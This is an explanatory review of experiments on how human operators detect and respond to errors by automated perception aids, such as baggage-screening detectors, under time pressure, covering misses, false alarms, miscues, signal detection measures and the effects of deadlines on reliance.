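# How people respond to erroneous automated perception and explanations under time pressure

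## The monitoring task and the ways it can go wrong

Automated perception is the use of machines to report what is in a scene, such as a pedestrian ahead of a car, a crack in a metal part or a pistol in a suitcase. Because these systems make mistakes, many organisations have an operator who watches the output and can correct, reject or override it. The operator often has only seconds to do so. Some systems also display an explanation, such as words or highlights, that gives the reason for a report, and the explanation can be wrong too.

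Airport baggage screening is a clear example of the task. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, had 112 professional screeners work through a simulation of it. Each screener saw X-ray images of cabin bags, some with a red frame around an area that might contain explosives. They had 15 seconds per image, a limit that many airports use, to click "OK" or "NOT OK", and could overrule any frame. The machine framed 48 of the 64 bombs and also put frames on 32 images that contained no bomb. Two in five frames were therefore wrong, even though the machine was right on 91 percent of all 534 images, because only 12 percent of the images contained bombs. If only one bag in a hundred held a bomb, about one in ten of the same machine's frames would be correct.

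That machine detected explosives. Newer systems detect guns and knives by their shape. *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security*, from the airport operator Fraport, announced their regular use on more than 50 scanners at Frankfurt, where security staff still make the final decision. The Swiss research centre CASRA surveyed ten suppliers of such systems for its *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023). The screener usually gets little more than a coloured box, because most suppliers hide the object's category and the machine's confidence by default. Most of the suppliers that gave figures reported detection rates above 80 percent and false alarm rates below 5 percent on average. Each used its own set of items, so the figures are only a rough guide.

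For each bag, the screener has to look at the image, read the machine's report (a frame or no frame), compare the two, decide which to believe, and click before time runs out. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) describes both people and machines as control loops of this kind. Each forms a picture of the current state, compares it with a reference, and acts on any gap between them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides oversight of an AI system into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening.

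On a real screen, the steps do not stay in order because the frame appears with the image. The screener's own look at the bag is therefore hardly independent of the machine's report. Huegli and colleagues point to eye-tracking research in which people mainly inspected the marked areas. Checking a frame means examining one region, but checking the absence of a frame is much more work because the screener has to search the whole bag for something the machine may have missed. A screener who does that thoroughly on every image saves little effort by using the machine.

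### Wrong reports and wrong explanations

A perception error is a wrong machine report about what is present, what it is or where it is. It takes four forms, with invented examples here from baggage screening:

| Perception error | In the bag | On the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Machine miss | A knife, edge-on beneath a laptop | No frame |
| Machine false alarm | A metal bag support, nothing prohibited | A frame around the support |
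| Misclassification | A pistol magazine | A frame around it, with the label "tool" |
| Miscue | A knife in a side pocket | A frame around a harmless object elsewhere |

The suppliers in CASRA's survey said that misses occur when objects overlap in the image or lie at an awkward angle. Long, pointed metal objects such as bag supports set off false alarms because they resemble knives. Misclassification becomes more frequent as the displayed categories become finer, though a screener who sees only a box with no label cannot notice it.

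Unlike an ordinary false alarm, a miscue draws attention away from a real target. In the simulation by Huegli and colleagues, the machine detected only explosives, so a wrong frame on a bag that held a knife falsely indicated a bomb and also pointed away from the knife. They varied the type of wrong frame between groups. One group saw wrong frames only on harmless bags, another only on bags that held a gun or knife outside the frame, and a third saw both.

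When the machine also explains its alarm, the explanation can be wrong too. Suppose it outlines the part of the image that triggered the alarm and adds a few words. If the frame contains a real knife and the outline follows the blade, the report and the explanation are both right. If the machine frames a bag support as a knife and outlines the long metal edge that did trigger the alarm, the report is wrong but the explanation is right. This combination is useful because the screener can see how the mistake happened.

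The report can be right while the explanation is wrong, as when the frame sits on a real knife but the outline falls on a belt buckle beside it. A screener who relies on the outline may then dismiss a correct alarm. The report and explanation are both wrong when the machine frames the bag support and cites a "serrated blade with handle", which the object does not have. The explanation then supports the mistake, and the screener can find evidence against it only in the image itself. Few experiments vary both these combinations and the time limit. Huegli and colleagues, for instance, gave every screener the same 15 seconds and no explanation.

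### Following advice and trusting silence

In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of operator error. In an error of omission, the operator fails to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. In an error of commission, the operator follows the aid's advice without checking it against other available information, or even though that information contradicts it.

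Skitka tested both with 80 undergraduates in a simplified flight simulator. Participants used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges for events that required a button press. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong advice on another six. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for participants without it. Those with the aid followed its wrong advice an average of 3.92 times out of six, and almost a quarter of them followed it every time.

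The result is uncomfortable because these students knew that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. They even underrated the aid, putting its accuracy at about 82 percent when it was 94. Their doubts evidently did not lead them to check it on specific events. The aid did help when it was right, with participants making about 83 correct responses on those events, compared with about 72 for participants without it. Skitka varied whether participants had the aid, gave no explanations, and always let them act on the gauges instead.

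The figure of 3.92 out of six comes from students who were holding a joystick in one hand, so it can't be assumed to hold for other people and conditions. The professional screeners whom Huegli and colleagues tested in 2025 followed correct frames far more often than incorrect ones, and they had the evidence for and against each frame on the same image.

A related pair of terms describes what people do whether or not the machine is right. Compliance is acting on an alert, and reliance is trusting the machine's silence. Huegli and colleagues measured compliance as the share of framed images on which the screener marked the framed area and reported a prohibited item, counting correct and incorrect frames alike. Neither behaviour is a fault in itself, since a good machine deserves a good deal of both. Complying with a false alarm produces an error of commission, while relying on a silence that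 hides a machine miss produces an error of omission. (The word "overreliance" is broader than its root suggests: it covers accepting any wrong output, alert or silence.)

An organisation can also set either behaviour by rule. *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* (Bielby, 2026) reports European approval of a detector for "alarm-only" screening, in which operators skip the routine review of images and attend only to bags that require intervention. Operators must then rely on the detector. If it misses a knife, they will not normally see the image, so their skill and vigilance cannot help. For alarms, Huegli and colleagues recommend requiring screeners to send every bag with an explosives alarm to a second search and still inspect the image for other weapons.

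### Separating skill from suspicion

Counts of caught errors cannot tell a sharp operator from a merely suspicious one. Someone who rejects everything the machine reports will catch every mistake it makes. Signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions under uncertainty, deals with this by counting two rates. The hit rate H is the share of wrong machine outputs that the operator flags or overrides. The false report rate F is the share of correct outputs that the operator flags or overrides anyway. From these come two measures:

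d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z gives the point on the standard normal curve (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) below which a given proportion of the area lies. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas assume that every output gives the operator some amount of evidence that something is wrong. This amount follows one bell curve for right outputs and another, with the same spread, for wrong outputs. Wrong outputs produce more evidence on average, but the curves overlap. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the centres of the curves. The criterion, c, is the amount of evidence at which the operator reports an error, measured from the midpoint between the centres. It is positive when the operator is reluctant to report errors and negative when the operator reports them readily.

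Three hypothetical operators with the same sensitivity work through the 534 images from the checkpoint simulation. The machine was wrong on 48 of them (16 missed bombs and 32 wrong frames) and right on the other 486.

| Operator | H | F | d' | c | Errors caught | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2 | 1 | 24 | 11 |
| Neutral | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2 | 0 | 40 | 77 |
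| Suspicious | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2 | −1 | 47 | 243 |

The suspicious operator catches nearly twice as many errors as the reluctant one but is no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Even the neutral operator makes more false reports than catches, because most outputs are correct. The best place to draw the line depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) face the same trade-off in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, where they combine the decisions of inspectors and machines. They recommend a rule that favors rejecting bags where safety demands are strict, and one that favors clearing them where passenger flow is heavy.

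Many studies count the weapon in the bag as the signal, rather than the machine's error, so a participant can have a high d' for weapons without monitoring the machine at all. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) gave 18 graduate students 9 seconds per image and an aid that marked suspected items with a red rectangle. Zhou varied the aid's reliability and how it presented its advice, including whether it showed lower confidence in some judgements. The most reliable version was right 90 percent of the time, which corresponds to a d' of 2.56 for detecting forbidden items. A student who copied its every judgement would also have scored 2.56 but caught none of its errors.

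Researchers have only fairly recently applied signal detection theory to people who oversee AI systems. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying it to the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs. Gaube and colleagues (2026) built it into their general framework, describing monitoring as a "signal detection task". They add that the overseer must have access to evidence of a problem, notice it and interpret it correctly, conditions that the formulas leave out. In their account, a cue may appear too briefly to be noticed, or too close to the failure for noticing it to help. The framework is a proposal, not an experimental result, but it makes clear that a low d' need not be the operator's fault.

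### Awareness, and the time it takes

An operator's evidence against a machine's report depends on how well the operator understands what is going on. Researchers call this understanding situational awareness. The standard definition, which IEEE's *Situational Awareness* traces to a 1995 paper by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending their meaning, and projecting their likely future. For example, the supervisor of an automated car perceives a pedestrian at the kerb, understands that the car's display shows nobody there, and anticipates that the car will not slow down. Baggage screening requires little projection because the image does not move, which is a reason to be cautious about applying results from screening studies to driving.

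An operator has to understand the machine as well as the scene, and knowing facts about the machine may not be enough. In *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025) gave 33 screeners either basic or detailed information about a detection system, then asked them to explain its correct and incorrect suggestions. The detailed information raised scores on a knowledge test but did not improve the screeners' mental models, their working picture of how the system behaves. One way to measure awareness itself is to plant errors for the operator to find. Many airports already do something similar by projecting fictional weapons into images of passengers' bags, as Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*.

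People are under time pressure when they have less time than they need to check the machine's report fully. The simplest source is a fixed deadline. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, allowed 5 or 10 seconds per bag, and Rieger and Manzey (2020) included a condition with 4.5 seconds. A deadline doesn't always create time pressure, however. Huegli and colleagues gave their screeners 15 seconds, but typical response times on images with bombs were between 3 and 4 seconds, so the limit probably seldom mattered for those images. Passport control uses target times, which are looser than fixed deadlines. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* cites targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger, whereas people who compare two faces at their own pace take 5 or 6 seconds on average. Whether the target limits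 the time for comparing faces depends on what else the officer has to do for each passenger.

A supervisor watching a moving scene has limited time to respond and isn't told how much. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second, so it would reach a pedestrian 40 metres ahead in less than three seconds, and braking takes up much of that time. The supervisor has to judge how much time remains from the same scene that the machine may have misread, and cannot make up for a late start by working faster at the end.

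Competing tasks reduce the time available for a task without shortening its deadline. In Skitka's simulator, a gauge stayed in its red zone for 10 seconds, which is ample time to read it and press a button. But participants also had to track a moving target continuously with a joystick, so they had to look away from the target each time they checked the gauges.

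## Reactions to misses, false alarms and misplaced cues

In theory, false alarms should make an operator less likely to act on alerts (compliance), while misses should make the operator less likely to assume that all is well when there is no alert (reliance). If a machine raises many false alarms but never misses anything, a sensible operator will check each alert and otherwise ignore the task that the machine monitors.

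Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; journal version 2007), tested whether people behave this way. Their 32 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they watched a gauge. To make the gauge hard to read, the researchers based its value on two moving indicators and changed the safe range on every trial. Participants had to press a button when the gauge left that range, which it did on 40 of the 80 trials. They had at least 18 seconds to respond, so the pressure came from the joystick task rather than a deadline.

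One group had no aid, and a second had a perfect aid, a synthesised voice that spoke whenever the gauge failed. In the third group, the voice spoke at all 40 failures but also on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. In the fourth, it gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty aids were therefore right on 60 percent of trials. Participants knew in advance which kind of error to expect, received no explanations, and could always overrule the aid.

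| Aid | Sensitivity to gauge failures (d') | Response time, all failures | Response time after a correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s | n/a |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

The group with the miss-prone aid behaved much as the theory predicts. They responded to its rare alerts as quickly as people with a perfect aid, and they watched the gauge so closely when it was silent that they overlooked only 5 percent of the failures it missed. The group whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to act on a correct alert as people with the perfect aid, presumably because they checked the gauge first. They still accepted 35 percent of the false alarms, and they did worse on the gauge than people with no aid.

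Dixon and colleagues measured joystick tracking error in the first seconds of each trial, before any alert or failure. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so participants could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard the voice alert. Yet their average tracking error was 243, against roughly 100 to 130 for the groups with no aid or a perfect one, so they were evidently looking at the gauge anyway. False alarms had reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses had reduced only reliance, so the two are not independent.

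Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons but did not test them. One is that the voice spoke on 72 of 80 trials for the false-alarm group, and each alert drew attention away from the joystick. This can't fully explain the result, because tracking suffered before the voice had spoken. Another possibility is that people notice a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss until the trial ends. They may then conclude that the aid is bad overall, without distinguishing what it is bad at.

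This experiment was small, with about eight people per group, and its aid had an extreme false alarm rate, giving alerts on four in five uneventful trials. A less extreme aid produced a different result. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports two experiments in which student pilots did a tracking task while watching for aircraft on a collision course. The alert was right about 75 percent of the time. It produced equal numbers of misses and false alarms in the first experiment, and four false alarms for every miss in the second. With more false alarms, the pilots complied less, but they tracked better and judged conflicts more accurately.

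Wickens and Colcombe had expected a similar result because an alert that seldom misses lets a pilot look away from the traffic display, and a pilot who hesitates over an alert sees more of the two flight paths before deciding. However, they compared their alert with a balanced one, not a miss-prone one. Their alert also gave false alarms on about half of the harmless events, compared with 80 percent in the gauge experiment. A moderate rate of false alarms may therefore leave reliance intact even if a very high rate destroys it.

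### How reliable an aid has to be

On average, the two faulty aids in the gauge experiment left people worse off than no aid. In a 2007 synthesis of published experiments on imperfect diagnostic aids, Wickens and Dixon related each aid's reliability to how much better or worse people did with it than without it, looking for the level below which an aid stopped helping. Later accounts of the result differ slightly. Schuler and Yang put the threshold at 70 percent in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, while Wickens and Colcombe put it at around 75 percent, or a d' of 1.35. An aid that detects 75 percent of targets and raises a false alarm on 25 percent of the other cases has that d', since z(0.75) − z(0.25) is about 1.35.

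A percentage is an awkward way to state such a threshold, because the share of correct responses depends on how rare the targets are. In Schuler and Yang's own experiment, from the early 2020s, 32 of 100 trials contained a threat and the aid was right on 80. An aid that never sounded an alarm would have been right on 68, almost enough to meet the threshold. In the airport simulation by Huegli and colleagues, a machine that never drew a frame would have been right about bombs 88 percent of the time. The version of the threshold stated in d' avoids this problem. Neither version accounts for how well the operator does alone, which matters just as much, since a poor aid can still help an operator who does worse than the aid.

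Wickens and Colcombe note that operators may keep depending on an aid that falls below the threshold, even when they would do better to ignore it. In Schuler and Yang's experiment, participants checked an aid less often as the trials went on. The 41 university students had 10 seconds per trial to keep a target centred and search four photographs for a human figure. They could see either the target or the photographs, but not both, and lost half a second whenever they switched. The aid announced "danger" or "safe" without an explanation, and the students could check its messages against the photographs. They acted on 29 percent of its "danger" messages without looking at the photographs in the first 25 trials, and on 54 percent in the last 25. For "safe" messages, the share rose from 44 to 65 percent.

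The averages describe few of the students, because by the end about 15 of the 41 followed nearly every alert without looking, and about as many almost never did so. Scores on the threat task stayed flat while tracking scores rose by almost a third, so the students had in effect used the aid to free attention for the joystick. Schuler and Yang tested only one level of reliability, which the students had to discover for themselves.

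### Boxes slightly off, and boxes on the wrong thing

The threshold comes from studies in which people often had a second task. Even a very poor aid may help when people can take their time to check its output on the same image. In an online study by de Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert (2024), *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, paid crowd workers counted the sea creatures in photographs of aquariums. About 36 people took part in each version of the task. They worked at their own pace, saw no explanations, and could enter any number. In most versions, red boxes marked the creatures that a detector had supposedly found. The researchers had altered the boxes by hand to produce specific errors.

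| What the workers saw | Average counting error | Average time per image | Trust (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 3.7 | 18.6 s | n/a |
| Correct boxes | 1.5 | 17.0 s | 63.7 |
| Shifted boxes | 1.3 | 29.7 s | 62.5 |
| Twice as many boxes, half of them spurious | 2.5 | 21.9 s | 28.8 |
| Half the boxes missing | 2.2 | 17.9 s | 23.9 |

The shifted boxes had an "intersection over union" of 0.5, a common pass mark for detectors. This means that the area shared by the machine's box and the correct box is half the total area they cover. If the boxes are the same size, the machine's box covers two thirds of the correct one. The shift did not significantly harm accuracy or trust, but people took almost 13 seconds longer per image, time that an operator with a deadline might not have. Using small dots instead of boxes avoided most of the delay. When de Witte and colleagues shifted the dots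 by a comparable amount, people took 18.5 seconds and made an average error of 1.5.

Spurious and missing boxes significantly reduced both accuracy and trust compared with correct boxes. Still, people with either kind of error counted better than people with no boxes, even though half the boxes were spurious in one version and half the creatures had no box in the other. Shifted boxes were also less of a problem in this task than they could be in others, because a count does not depend on exactly where each creature is.

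Unlike a shifted box, which still touches its object, a miscue lands on something else. When Huegli and colleagues tested professional screeners in 2025, knife detection was about 8 percentage points higher in the group whose wrong frames all fell on harmless bags than in the groups that saw miscues. The analysis excluded 13 of the 112 screeners because they had incomplete trials or unusually low detection rates. The results for guns, which are easier to see, were less clear. Bomb detection was between 90 and 93 percent in every group, and response times did not differ reliably.

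The 8 points probably understate the effect of a single miscue, since only half of the 32 knife images in the miscue group carried one. The mixed group's result is harder to explain, because its screeners found no more knives than the miscue group even though only a quarter of their knife images carried a miscue. Huegli and colleagues suggest that predictability helped the miscue group. If every wrong frame falls on a bag with a weapon in it, a screener who rejects the frame learns to keep looking. In the mixed group, a bag with a wrong frame might or might not contain a knife.

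The screeners rejected many of the wrong frames, most often in the group where every wrong frame was a miscue. But after rejecting a frame, they evidently did not always find the knife. The proposed explanation is that people tend to stop searching once they have dealt with a conspicuous object, though the experiment can't confirm this without eye tracking. The experiment also had no group without frames, so it can't show whether screeners would have found more knives unaided.

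Students in a 2005 baggage study, which Huegli and colleagues cite, did much worse than the professionals, missing most of the knives when the machine marked the wrong place. The students saw greyscale images, while the professionals saw colour, which makes weapons easier to spot. But weapons were far more common in the 2025 simulation than at a real checkpoint, and Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more damage where weapons are rare.

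### When the cue replaces the search

A more direct cue can make its errors harder to catch. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) had 56 psychology students wear an augmented-reality headset, which overlays images on the wearer's view. Each student studied a picture of a toy-brick object for five seconds, then looked for the object among 48 similar ones. They searched with a green arrow pointing to the object, with a small map marking its position, with a picture of it that stayed in view, and with no cue.

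The cues were always right for half the students and wrong on two of every twelve trials for the other half. On those two trials, the object was missing from the room and the cue led to a lookalike, which students could reject by selecting a plain blue block meaning "not present". Strictly, this was misclassification rather than miscuing, because there was no target elsewhere to find. Students worked at their own pace and received no explanation of the cues.

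Across all trials, accuracy was about 13 percent lower in the group with imperfect cues, while average response time was the same in both groups. The cue was wrong on one trial in six. When the arrow was wrong, accuracy fell from 89 to 13 percent. Averaged over all trials, that 76-point drop is almost 13 points, so the wrong cues can account for most of the loss. Students also responded more slowly when a cue was wrong, even when the cue was an arrow. Some may have sensed a problem and accepted the lookalike anyway.

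A simple model of search helps to explain the effect. A person who inspects objects one by one will find the target, on average, halfway through. The search time is then

a + nT/2

where n is the number of objects, T is the time needed to inspect and dismiss one, and a is the time taken to confirm the target and respond. A correct arrow reduces this to a + T. Warden and colleagues estimated T at about 0.4 seconds, so with 48 objects the arrow should save a little over 9 seconds. The measured saving was about 10.

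The arrow removes the search, so confirming the object is the only chance to notice that the cue is wrong. Students with the arrow had to compare the object with a picture they remembered. Those with the picture still in view could compare the two directly, and they were right 43 percent of the time when the cue was wrong. That is much better than 13 percent but still poor, and on average they were slower than with no cue.

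### Misses that people forgive

The lookalikes were plausible errors because they closely resembled the target. People seem to judge a machine partly by whether they can understand how it went wrong, which researchers call the plausibility of an error. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) studied this in three experiments, each with 33 laypeople. Participants saw 48 sequences of ten images showing people standing, walking or lying near railway tracks. Müller placed red ellipses by hand to mark the people an AI had supposedly detected. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100 and explained each rating in writing.

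Participants could study the original and marked images side by side for as long as they liked before rating them, and sessions lasted up to two and a half hours. They did not drive or stop a train, so the experiments measure how people judge errors they have had time to find, but not whether they would find them in time.

In the first experiment, sequences in which the AI marked everyone received an average of 95. The average fell to 66 when the AI missed someone who was hard to see, for example because of distance or an obstruction, and to 54 when it missed someone in plain sight. Most of the drop came from missing anyone at all, and how visible the person was made a smaller difference.

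The position of the missed person affected ratings most. When the missed person was harder to see, the AI received an average rating of 36 if that person was on the tracks close to the train and 82 if they were far away and clear of the tracks. Participants judged the AI by the danger even though an instruction video had told them that it could only detect people and could not judge danger. They may have been rating it as a system for avoiding collisions, when the task was to rate a detector.

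The effect of plausibility is difficult to isolate. A person who looks tiny is usually far away, so the train may still have time to brake. Such people also tended to appear early in a sequence, so the AI seemed merely slow to detect them. When it missed someone in plain sight, it had often marked that person a moment earlier. Müller acknowledges that differences in danger or consistency could partly explain why people seemed more forgiving of misses in difficult cases.

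Forgiving the AI for missing people who are hard to see could be a mistake when an operator has only seconds to act. If the AI misses a person half hidden behind a signal box, the operator will probably have trouble seeing that person too. The operator has a much better chance of catching a miss in plain sight, even though it looks more foolish. Participants were similarly generous about detections they could not check. When the AI marked a distant dot that they couldn't identify, some praised its superior eyesight. Participants did not become noticeably more suspicious of such detections in the second experiment, even though the AI also made false alarms.

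### Are false alarms worse than misses?

That second experiment appears to contradict the gauge study. False alarms, such as a mark on a safety vest or a poster of a person, received an average rating of 79, compared with 65 for misses. Much of this gap came from position, because the missed people were sometimes on the tracks but the falsely marked objects almost never were. When Müller compared only errors beside the tracks, misses were rated lower than false alarms only when the errors were close to the train. In the third experiment, adding a false alarm to a miss lowered the rating by only about 6 points, whereas false alarms alone had lowered it by 16 in the second.

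The studies differ in how hard it was to notice an error. In the gauge task, participants had to look away from the joystick and do mental arithmetic to check an alert, whereas in the train task they could see every error clearly. Müller points to a 2006 study that fits this explanation, in which easy misses and easy false alarms did similar damage to trust. The counting study by de Witte and colleagues also fits, because the average errors with spurious and missing boxes were similar. This was despite the study including twice as many spurious boxes as missing ones, so that anyone who only counted boxes would have made twice as large an error with the spurious ones.

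The consequences of each error also matter. A false alarm on a railway may cause a needless stop, while a miss may kill someone. The gauge study treated both errors as equally bad, but no other weighting would reverse its result in favour of miss-prone aids, because the false alarms led participants to make more errors of both kinds. Based on how often participants agreed with their aids, those with the false-alarm-prone aid overlooked about 3 of the 40 failures and made about 12 false reports, compared with about 2 and 7 for those with the miss-prone aid.

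The finding that false alarms are worse than misses might reverse when misses are rare. Participants in the gauge study knew that their aid missed most failures, so they watched for them and caught nearly all. In Skitka's flight simulator, where misses were rare, participants overlooked about 40 percent of the events that the aid failed to announce. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough. The finding seems most reliable for machines that make many errors of either kind, and least reliable for good detectors that rarely miss anything.

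Trust and performance often changed independently in these experiments, so trust ratings would not settle the question. The airport screeners missed more knives because of miscues, but their average trust in the machine was about 3 on a 7-point scale whether or not they had seen any. Huegli and colleagues suggest that the screeners judged the machine by how well it found bombs, which was its job. The crowd workers' trust fell by more than half when boxes were missing or spurious, although the remainingTool boxes still helped them count. When the boxes were shifted, their trust held steady but the work took far longer. People seem to trust a machine less for errors they can see, and an airport that surveyed its screeners about the frames could easily fail to learn that some of them were drawing attention away from knives.

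## What a deadline does to the use of machine advice

Accepting a machine's report is faster than checking it, so researchers have often expected people to rely on machines more as deadlines tighten. This could improve people's performance if the machine is better at the task than a hurried person.

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, tested how a deadline affects the use of automated advice in two laboratory experiments on luggage screening. Participants had 4.5 seconds to inspect some X-ray images and 9 seconds to inspect others. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid, and some had a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before participants inspected the image. In the second, it gave its advice after they had inspected the image but before their final decision. Participants could overrule the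 aid in both experiments. Neither experiment varied explanations.

The shorter time limit harmed performance with or without an aid when the advice came first, but harmed only the people who worked alone when the advice came afterwards. Time pressure never improved overall performance, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself.

### Who looks first

The most likely reason order mattered is that the deadline applied to the inspection. A person who inspects the image first forms an opinion without the aid's influence, then receives advice whose accuracy the deadline has not reduced. Someone who looked too hastily to be sure probably knows it and can defer to the aid.

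Advice is harder to use well when it comes before the search. People have to remember it while searching and may search less carefully because of it, so their conclusion is no longer an independent check. But participants can't simply have copied the advice, because the highly reliable aid would then have kept their performance up. They seem to have continued searching, with less time, and relied on what they found. This explanation is an inference from the results, and the comparison is not conclusive because Rieger and Manzey changed when the advice came between two experiments rather than within one.

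A 2021 experiment by Rieger and colleagues looked more closely at what people do when the advice comes first. The 45 participants, all novices, had either 5 or 10 seconds to check each bag for a weapon. On half the trials, a red or green signal showed whether an aid had detected one, and the aid was right 85 percent of the time. Participants saw the whole bag for a fifth of a second, then uncovered it piece by piece with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of it each person searched.

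Accuracy was 90.4 percent in the group with 10 seconds and 83.7 percent in the group with 5, and most of the difference came from missed weapons. The shorter limit did about as much harm with the aid as without it, and there was no sign that hurried people depended on the aid more. They arguably should have. Sensitivity to weapons, averaged over trials with and without the aid, was 2.81 with 10 seconds and 1.96 with 5. The aid alone scored 2.59, so it was worse than the unhurried group but better than the hurried one. (In plain accuracy, the aid's advantage over the hurried group was only about one percentage point.)

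The hurried group also needed more evidence before reporting a weapon. Heavier dependence on the aid would have had the opposite effect, because almost all of its errors were false alarms. But part of the shift may be an artefact, because participants knew that running out of time counted as answering "no weapon".

The time people have to weigh advice matters separately from the time they have to look at the problem. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants solved spatial reasoning problems and estimated counts. They answered unaided, saw an AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. The researchers limited the time before the first answer and the time after the suggestion. Less time before the first answer had different effects in the two tasks. Less time after the suggestion made participants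 less likely to follow it, and in general they tended to keep their first answers.

A deadline can reduce dependence on a machine as well as increase it. Anchoring, the tendency to start from the first available answer and adjust it too little, could explain both effects. Adjusting takes effort, and people stop sooner when they are hurried. People who are hurried while adjusting should therefore stay closer to whichever answer came first, the machine's or their own. In Rieger and Manzey's second experiment, the short limit applied to the inspection, so participants may have had a weak first answer and enough time to change it.

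Asking people to answer first usually takes longer, so if an airport allowed a fixed time per bag, screeners would have less time for the rest of the inspection. It also doesn't protect against a mistake that the person and the machine share. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, De Krijger, Sonnen and colleagues (2025) use the term "false confirmation" for cases where a pathologist makes an error and inaccurate AI output then reinforces it.

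### When overruling an aid pays off

It may seem odd that a person and an aid together should do worse than the aid alone, since the person can see the aid's answer and has extra information. But each time the person overrules a good aid, the aid is probably right. The arithmetic is simple if there are only two possible answers, such as "weapon" and "no weapon", because rejecting a wrong answer then always yields the right one. Let r be the share of the aid's outputs that are right. H and F are, as before, the shares of wrong and right outputs that the person rejects. Then

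joint accuracy = r(1 − F) + (1 − r)H

A person who accepts everything has an accuracy of r. Overruling the aid improves on that only if

H / F > r / (1 − r)

If an aid is right 90 percent of the time, a person has to reject wrong advice at more than nine times the rate they reject right advice to do better than they would by accepting all of it. At 95 percent, it has to be more than 19 times the rate. This probably explains much of why people so rarely perform as well as a highly reliable aid. It cannot be the only reason, because participants in Rieger and Manzey's experiments mostly performed worse than the less reliable aid too.

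The same formula shows how a deadline can do harm that is hard to see in overall accuracy. In an invented example, a person works through 1,000 images with an aid that is right on 900 of them. With enough time, they accept 95 percent of the right advice and reject 50 percent of the wrong advice. When rushed, they accept 97 percent of the right advice and reject 25 percent of the wrong advice.

| | With time | Rushed |
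|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 900) | 855 | 873 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 100) | 50 | 25 |
| Right decisions (of 1,000) | 905 | 898 |
| Overall accuracy | 90.5% | 89.8% |

Under a deadline, accuracy falls by less than one percentage point, but the person catches only half as many machine errors. Accuracy falls so little because right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice, so accepting slightly more of the right advice makes up for most of the missed errors. In signal detection terms, the person's sensitivity to the aid's errors drops from 1.64 to 1.21, which means they are worse at telling wrong advice from right. Their criterion rises from 0.82 to 1.28, which means they are also more reluctant to reject advice.

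The rushed person lets through 25 more of the aid's errors but makes 18 fewer false reports. That is worse overall if the errors are missed bombs and the false reports are bags that staff open needlessly. Researchers who measured only overall accuracy would probably miss this change. If every image counts as an independent observation, they would need about 14,500 images in each condition for the difference in accuracy to reach twice its standard error, but only about 280 for the difference in caught errors to do so.

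The example assumes that rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer, which often isn't true when there are more than two possibilities. Some of the screeners, for example, rejected a misplaced frame but then overlooked the knife elsewhere in the bag. If only 80 percent of the rejections of wrong advice led to the right answer, the person with enough time would make 895 right decisions, fewer than the 900 from accepting everything.

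### Gains from leaning on the machine

In some experiments, time pressure improved results by making people depend on a good aid. *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), a conference paper, was an early report of this effect. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes a related 2009 study by Rice and Keller. Participants tended to ignore a highly reliable aid when they had enough time, and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply with it and did as well as the aid or better.

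This seems to contradict Rieger and Manzey, but the formula suggests when to expect each result. Depending on the aid helps if it is much better than the person would be in the same few seconds. In the 2013 experiment, which varied both time pressure and search difficulty, the benefit was smaller when targets were easy to find, presumably because people needed the aid less. Rieger and colleagues add that the earlier studies used much tighter time limits than theirs, which may have left participants with little choice but to follow the aid. The gains therefore come from situations in which the person contributes little, and they do not show who would catch the aid's mistakes.

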